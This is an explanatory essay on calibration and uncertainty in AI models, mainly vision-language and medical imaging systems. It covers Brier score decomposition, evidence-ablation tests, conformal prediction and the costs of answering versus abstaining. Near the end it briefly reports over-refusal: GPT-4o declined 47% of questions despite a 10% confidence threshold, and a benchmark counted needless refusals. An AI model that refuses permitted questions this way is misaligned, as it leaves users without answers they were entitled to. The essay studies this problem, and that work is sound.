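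*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's trust in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers better. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This gives some support to the worry about Aeneas, since a detailed case for a restoration may persuade readers simply because it is detailed.

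Both experiments tested wording that applied to a whole answer. Marks on particular words are closer to Leiden brackets. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues studied such marks in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) by giving 30 programmers AI-written code with some parts highlighted. Highlighting the parts that the AI model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the parts that programmers were most likely to need to change helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits.

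This is useful evidence on the objection that people will ignore a text full of marks. A model may give "start" a low probability only because "begin" would fit equally well, and a reader who keeps checking such words without finding errors will soon stop checking. The programmers did benefit from marks on parts that were likely to be wrong, but they were looking for things to fix. Somebody skimming a transcript may pay less attention.

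In the doctor's message, "fifteen" should have a question mark because the alternative would change the dose, while an unclear "a" or "the" could go without one. I would still bracket every word supplied without any sound to support it, even an easy one, because readers would assume that unbracketed words were heard. The transcript of a bad recording could therefore have many brackets. Dow expected editors to complain about texts full of question marks, and suggested that they could instead print "conjectural restoration" as a heading over the whole inscription. For a voice message about medicine, it would be safer to leave the gaps empty and call the doctor back.

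## Measuring whether evidence and expectation were weighed correctly

A question mark in a transcript helps a reader only if the program's confidence depended on the sound. Calibration alone cannot show that it did. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. Model A ignores the images and gives every patient a 20% probability of disease. Model B gives 80% to 200 patients, of whom 160 have the disease, and 5% to the other 800, of whom 40 have it. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only Model B would help a doctor decide whom to examine first.

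### The Brier score and its three parts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that tells the two models apart. It counts disease as 1 and no disease as 0, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Model A: 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

Model B: 0.16 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.04 × (0.8 − 0)² + 0.04 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.76 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.07

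In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed where such differences come from. Take all the patients who received the same forecast p, and let f be the share of them who have the disease. Their average squared error is:

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the error that remains because the group still mixes sick and healthy people. Averaged over all groups, that second term equals the variation in the whole population minus the variation between groups. If b is the share of all patients who have the disease, then:

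Brier score = b(1 − b) − average of (f − b)² + average of (p − f)²

Murphy called the three parts uncertainty, resolution and reliability. The last name is confusing, because a reliability of 0 is perfect. For Model B, the resolution is:

0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.09

| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
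| B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |
| B, with its forecasts rounded to 100% and 0% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Model B's advantage therefore comes entirely from resolution. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the uncertainty term is the score for always forecasting the base rate, so a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

Resolution should not be interpreted on its own because, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, it ignores direction. A model that gave every sick patient a 0% chance of being sick and every healthy patient a 100% chance would have the highest possible resolution and the worst possible Brier score.

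A good Brier score also doesn't show where the resolution came from. Model B could have reached 0.07 by reading the patients' notes without opening any images, much as a text-only model outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays. To find out what a system takes from the image, a tester has to change the image and see how the answer changes. The five tests below do this, starting with the simplest.

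### Remove the evidence

Without the images, Model B should report that they are missing and return to its prior of 20% for every patient. This lowers its estimate for some patients and raises it for others. If it still gives some patients 80% and others 5%, it is using something other than the images to distinguish them. That is a failure only if the model presents the result as a finding on the X-ray.

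High confidence without an image can be justified. If one person in 1,000 at a routine check-up has a disease, a model that never received the X-ray should be 99.9% sure that a given person doesn't have it. Testers should therefore check whether the model's confidence without the image matches how often the best guess from the remaining information is right.

The result also depends on how testers remove the image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, asked models 400 medical questions with the real image, a plain grey one, a scrambled one and none at all. Two of the models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version with further training on medical image questions:

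| Model | Real image | Grey image | Scrambled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Further trained | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

The real image raises the original model's score by 22 points compared with the last column, but raises the score of the model with extra training by only four. It raises both scores by about 13 points compared with the grey image. Tests that each remove the image in only one way could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the extra training.

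Zafar and colleagues also count how often a model is wrong with the real image but right with the scrambled one. This rate fell from 14.0% for the original model to 6.0% for their own model, CORAL, which they present as a reduction in visual hallucination. But CORAL also changed its answer less often when the image was scrambled (30%, compared with 48%), so it had fewer chances to go from wrong to right. Their figures also imply that the share of questions answered correctly only with the real image fell from 26.8% to 22.5%.

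### Degrade the evidence in steps

A model may handle a missing image well but fail on a poor one, so the next test removes the relevant evidence gradually. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) took 176 questions about objects in photographs and covered the object with a grey rectangle in four steps, from a quarter of its area to all of it. The accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fell from 64.2% to 35.8%. Covering an equally large area elsewhere lowered accuracy by less than one point, which confirms that the rectangle had removed relevant evidence.

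The model's average confidence fell too, but it rose in 43.6% of the individual steps. Muhamath treats each rise as a violation, because less evidence should not make an answer more reliable. This rule is too strict for a single case. The listener in the kitchen was 75% sure of "peel" after hearing a faint trace of a "wh", and rightly 90% sure when the cough covered the consonant completely. Muhamath accepts that the rule has exceptions, since a rectangle can hide a distracting detail or the surroundings can still reveal the answer. However, a calibrated system's confidence in its best answer cannot rise *on average* as evidence disappears.

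Counting rises can also exaggerate small changes. When the rectangle covered an irrelevant area, confidence barely changed, but it rose in 52.8% of steps because tiny fluctuations are upward about half the time. The paper's more striking figure, that 92% of the sequences contained at least one rise, adds little, because four independent steps with a 43.6% chance of a rise each would produce at least one in 90% of sequences.

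Muhamath then trained a separate program to estimate reliability while respecting the order of the steps. Its rate of rises fell from 33.0% to 30.3%, but it was still worse than the model's original confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Testers need to measure both properties because a program can improve on the first without doing well on the second.

### Replace the evidence with evidence for something else

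A model can rely on its prior when an image is degraded, but its estimate should change when the image is replaced with one that supports a different answer. If the tester swaps a suspicious X-ray for a normal one, Model B's estimate should fall from 80% to 5%. A model whose estimate stays near 80% has not used the new image.

Testers should record probabilities as well as answers, because replacing an object can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object a question asked about with an unrelated one, the models' preference for "yes" over "no" weakened but stayed stronger than with no image, probably because the rest of the scene still suggested the original object. A baseball field is some evidence for a glove, though it should not outweigh a clear view of something else in the player's hand.

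This test fails if the original answer is still correct for the new image. When Zafar and colleagues replaced images with very similar ones, accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. They see this as a sign that models rely less on medical images, but two nearly identical chest X-rays will often have the same correct answer. In their training data, they required the recorded answers to differ, but those may be answers to different questions. A reliable test needs someone to check that the correct answer to the same question changes with the image.

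### Set the evidence against the prior

The most informative test varies the evidence and the prior separately. A tester can keep the X-ray the same and tell the model that the patient comes from a group with a different base rate. Among the patients in the example, 80% of the sick and 5% of the healthy have an X-ray that Model B finds suspicious, which is a likelihood ratio of 16. The right probability for such a patient is then:

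| Share of the group with the disease | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A model that outputs 80% in every row isn't using the prior, and one that gives nearly the same answer for suspicious and clear X-rays isn't using the image. Researchers can express the degrees in between as a weight, as Barua and colleagues did for conflicts between text and images.

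Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for ordinary photographs, so it is much easier to test whether a model's answer shifts in the right direction than whether it shifts far enough. In five of the six models tested in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a prior from language had more influence when the colour in a picture was weaker, as it should. The paper also tried to predict the correct amount of influence from each model's own prior and evidence, but the prediction failed a calibration check, and the paper reports only the direction.

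### Score confidence separately at each level of evidence

A system can look well calibrated because its errors cancel out. For example, a system that always states 60% confidence might answer correctly on 90% of clear images and 30% of dark ones. If the test contains equal numbers of each, 60% of its answers are right and its calibration appears perfect. Scoring the two groups separately shows that it is 30 points too cautious with clear images and 30 points too confident with dark ones.

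Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on identifying food in 100 photographs, with four options for each. The model was right 99% of the time with clean photographs but only 22% of the time in very low light, slightly worse than guessing. Its stated confidence in very low light still averaged 87%. Testing with only the clean photographs would have revealed no problem except some underconfidence.

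Ferdous also examined the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. In most conditions, this separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence did, which is the basis for the paper's title. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because outside very low light the model made at most 13 errors per 100 photographs, and only one on clean ones. In very low light, the only condition with many errors, the word probabilities were barely better than chance.

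*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports a similar problem with larger inputs. Four models gave 17% of their wrong answers with high confidence when text, images and sound were clean, and 32% when all three were corrupted.

Testers need many cases at each level to measure this well, and the amount of blur is only a rough guide to how much evidence is left.

### Intervals and answer sets with a stated coverage

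These tests can show that a system's confidence is wrong, but they do not correct it. Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to the output of any program, even one whose confidence is unreliable. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) describes the usual version.

Suppose that a program estimates the width of a tumour from a fast MRI scan, and that a hospital wants intervals that contain the true width 90% of the time:

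1. The hospital sets aside 99 patients whose true widths it knows from full scans and whom the program has not seen in training.
2. It runs the program on their fast scans and records the size of each error.
3. It sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 4 millimetres.
4. For a new patient with an estimate of 12 millimetres, it reports 8 to 16.

If the new patient resembles the other 99, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. In general, for n patients and a permitted error rate α, the hospital uses the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

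The hospital would score how poorly each possible diagnosis fits the program's output and keep every diagnosis that scores below a threshold. The result is a set of diagnoses, such as "harmless mole or melanoma", and a larger set indicates more doubt.

*Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) applied a closely related method to knee scans made from a quarter of the usual measurements. A neural network predicted a range for every pixel, and the researchers scaled the ranges on 3,474 held-out images until at least 90% of the true pixel values would fall inside. They also enlarged electron microscope images of a fruit fly's brain. In these images, the ranges had zero width at every fourth pixel because the program had copied those pixels from its input. The ranges therefore showed which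 pixels the microscope had measured and which the program had filled in.

A radiologist may care more about a diagnosis than about individual pixels. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a program generates many images that could explain the same measurements, runs a disease classifier on each, and turns the spread of results into an interval with a stated coverage. They also propose continuing the scan when the interval is too wide, which replaces some of the guesswork with evidence.

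### Why average coverage can fail the patients who matter most

The 90% is an average over patients or pixels. If 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy reaches 90% coverage but misses all 100. In a knee scan of 320 by 320 pixels, 10,240 pixels can fall outside their ranges without breaking the guarantee, far more than a small lesion occupies. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn of this, so they also measured the error rate separately for pixels with narrow and wide ranges.

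Even a careful check of this kind can miss some details. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* reports a test in which details added to brain scans left almost no trace in the measurements and did not appear in the reconstruction. A range computed from those measurements would be nearly the same whether or not the details were there.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found the problem in photographs of seven skin conditions. The answer sets reached the intended coverage overall because those for common moles contained the right answer more often than necessary. Coverage was too low for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

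One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, but rare groups provide little data. With five patients, even an interval based on the largest error seen covers the next patient only five times in six, or 83%. Reaching 95% takes at least 19 patients. With fewer, the standard method returns an infinitely wide interval, which is correct but useless because it includes every possible value.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in forecasts for Alzheimer's disease. With a target of 90%, intervals calibrated on all patients covered only 82.5% of visits by those with the most severe symptoms, whose forecasts tended to have larger errors. Calibrating each group separately lowered this coverage to 77.5%. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, separately calibrated intervals covered 57.8%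 of visits, against a target of 95%. Zhong and colleagues reached the target for nearly every high-risk group by reusing data more efficiently and never letting a group's interval be narrower than the general one. This made the intervals about twice as wide for the patients with the most severe symptoms.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) discusses a proof that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual case unless the prediction intervals are infinitely wide on average. Hospitals therefore have to decide in advance which groups need their own coverage guarantee.

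### Choosing the base rate

Developers often test medical programs on collections with far more disease than a clinic would see. Suppose that Model B moves from its test set, where 20% of patients were sick, to a screening programme where 2% are. It recognises the disease exactly as well as before, but if it keeps giving 80% and 5%, its scores change:

| Forecasts in the screening programme | Brier score |
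|---|---|
| Model B, unchanged (80% and 5%) | 0.038 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.020 |
| Model B, adjusted to the new base rate (25% and 0.4%) | 0.016 |

Without an adjustment for how common the disease is, the model does worse than someone who never looks at an X-ray. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that changes in prevalence cause problems across 30 medical imaging tasks. The paper recommends estimating the prevalence where the model will be used, recalibrating the model, and choosing its decision rule and performance measure to match. Mehrtens and colleagues saw the coverage of conformal prediction fail too when they changed only the proportions of healthy and diseased samples.

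The adjustment assumes that sick patients look alike in both places. If the hospital's patients had advanced disease and screening finds mostly early cases, the likelihood ratio of 16 is wrong as well, and only new test data can correct it.

It can also be unclear which base rate to use. Patients who have coughed for months have a higher rate of disease than the general population, and a doctor may reasonably start from that higher rate. But if the model's input already included notes about the cough, the doctor would be counting the cough twice.

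### The cost of inventing answers and of refusing to answer

A system that weighs its evidence correctly still needs a rule for when to answer. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Under this rule, answering scores better on average than declining only if the probability of being right is above t. A penalty of 4 points corresponds to a threshold of 80%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so even a guess with little chance of being right scores better on average than declining.

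Developers also have to consider how often questions lack an answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, built 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated videos. In each pair, one question has an answer and the other does not, for example because a wall hides the outcome or the video ends too soon. They score models with:

score = accuracy × (correct refusals − needless refusals)

Accuracy and needless refusals are measured on the answerable questions, and correct refusals on the unanswerable ones. If the difference in brackets is negative, it counts as zero. A model that always or never refuses scores 0. Like d′, the difference increases as a model gets better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

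Without special instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 30% of the unanswerable questions and 1.5% of the answerable ones. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, these rates rose to 83% and 4.2%, and its score rose from 0.199 to 0.564. Whether a developer should add the instruction depends on two things that the score leaves out: how common unanswerable questions are, and how much worse an invented answer is than a needless refusal. For 1,000 questions, with a needless refusal costing 1:

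| Unanswerable questions | Instruction | Invented answers | Needless refusals | Total cost if an invention costs 1 | Total cost if an invention costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 7 | 15 | 22 | 85 |
| 1% | Yes | 2 | 42 | 43 | 59 |
| 10% | No | 70 | 14 | 84 | 714 |
| 10% | Yes | 17 | 38 | 55 | 208 |

If only 1% of questions are unanswerable, the instruction is worthwhile only when an invented answer is more than about five times as bad as a needless refusal. If 10% are unanswerable, it is worthwhile even when an invented answer is half as bad as a needless refusal.

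Telling a model the penalties and rewards for answering does not ensure that it acts on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites the opposite error in an older model, GPT-4o, which declined to answer 47% of questions although its instructions set the confidence threshold at only 10%. A developer can instead use separate software to compare the model's confidence with the threshold.

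A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence varies with its accuracy. The food model's stated confidence was about 87% for bright and dark photographs alike, so a threshold of 80% would let through nearly all of its wrong answers on dark photographs, and one much above 90% would block its good answers on bright ones. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the photograph before the model receives it.
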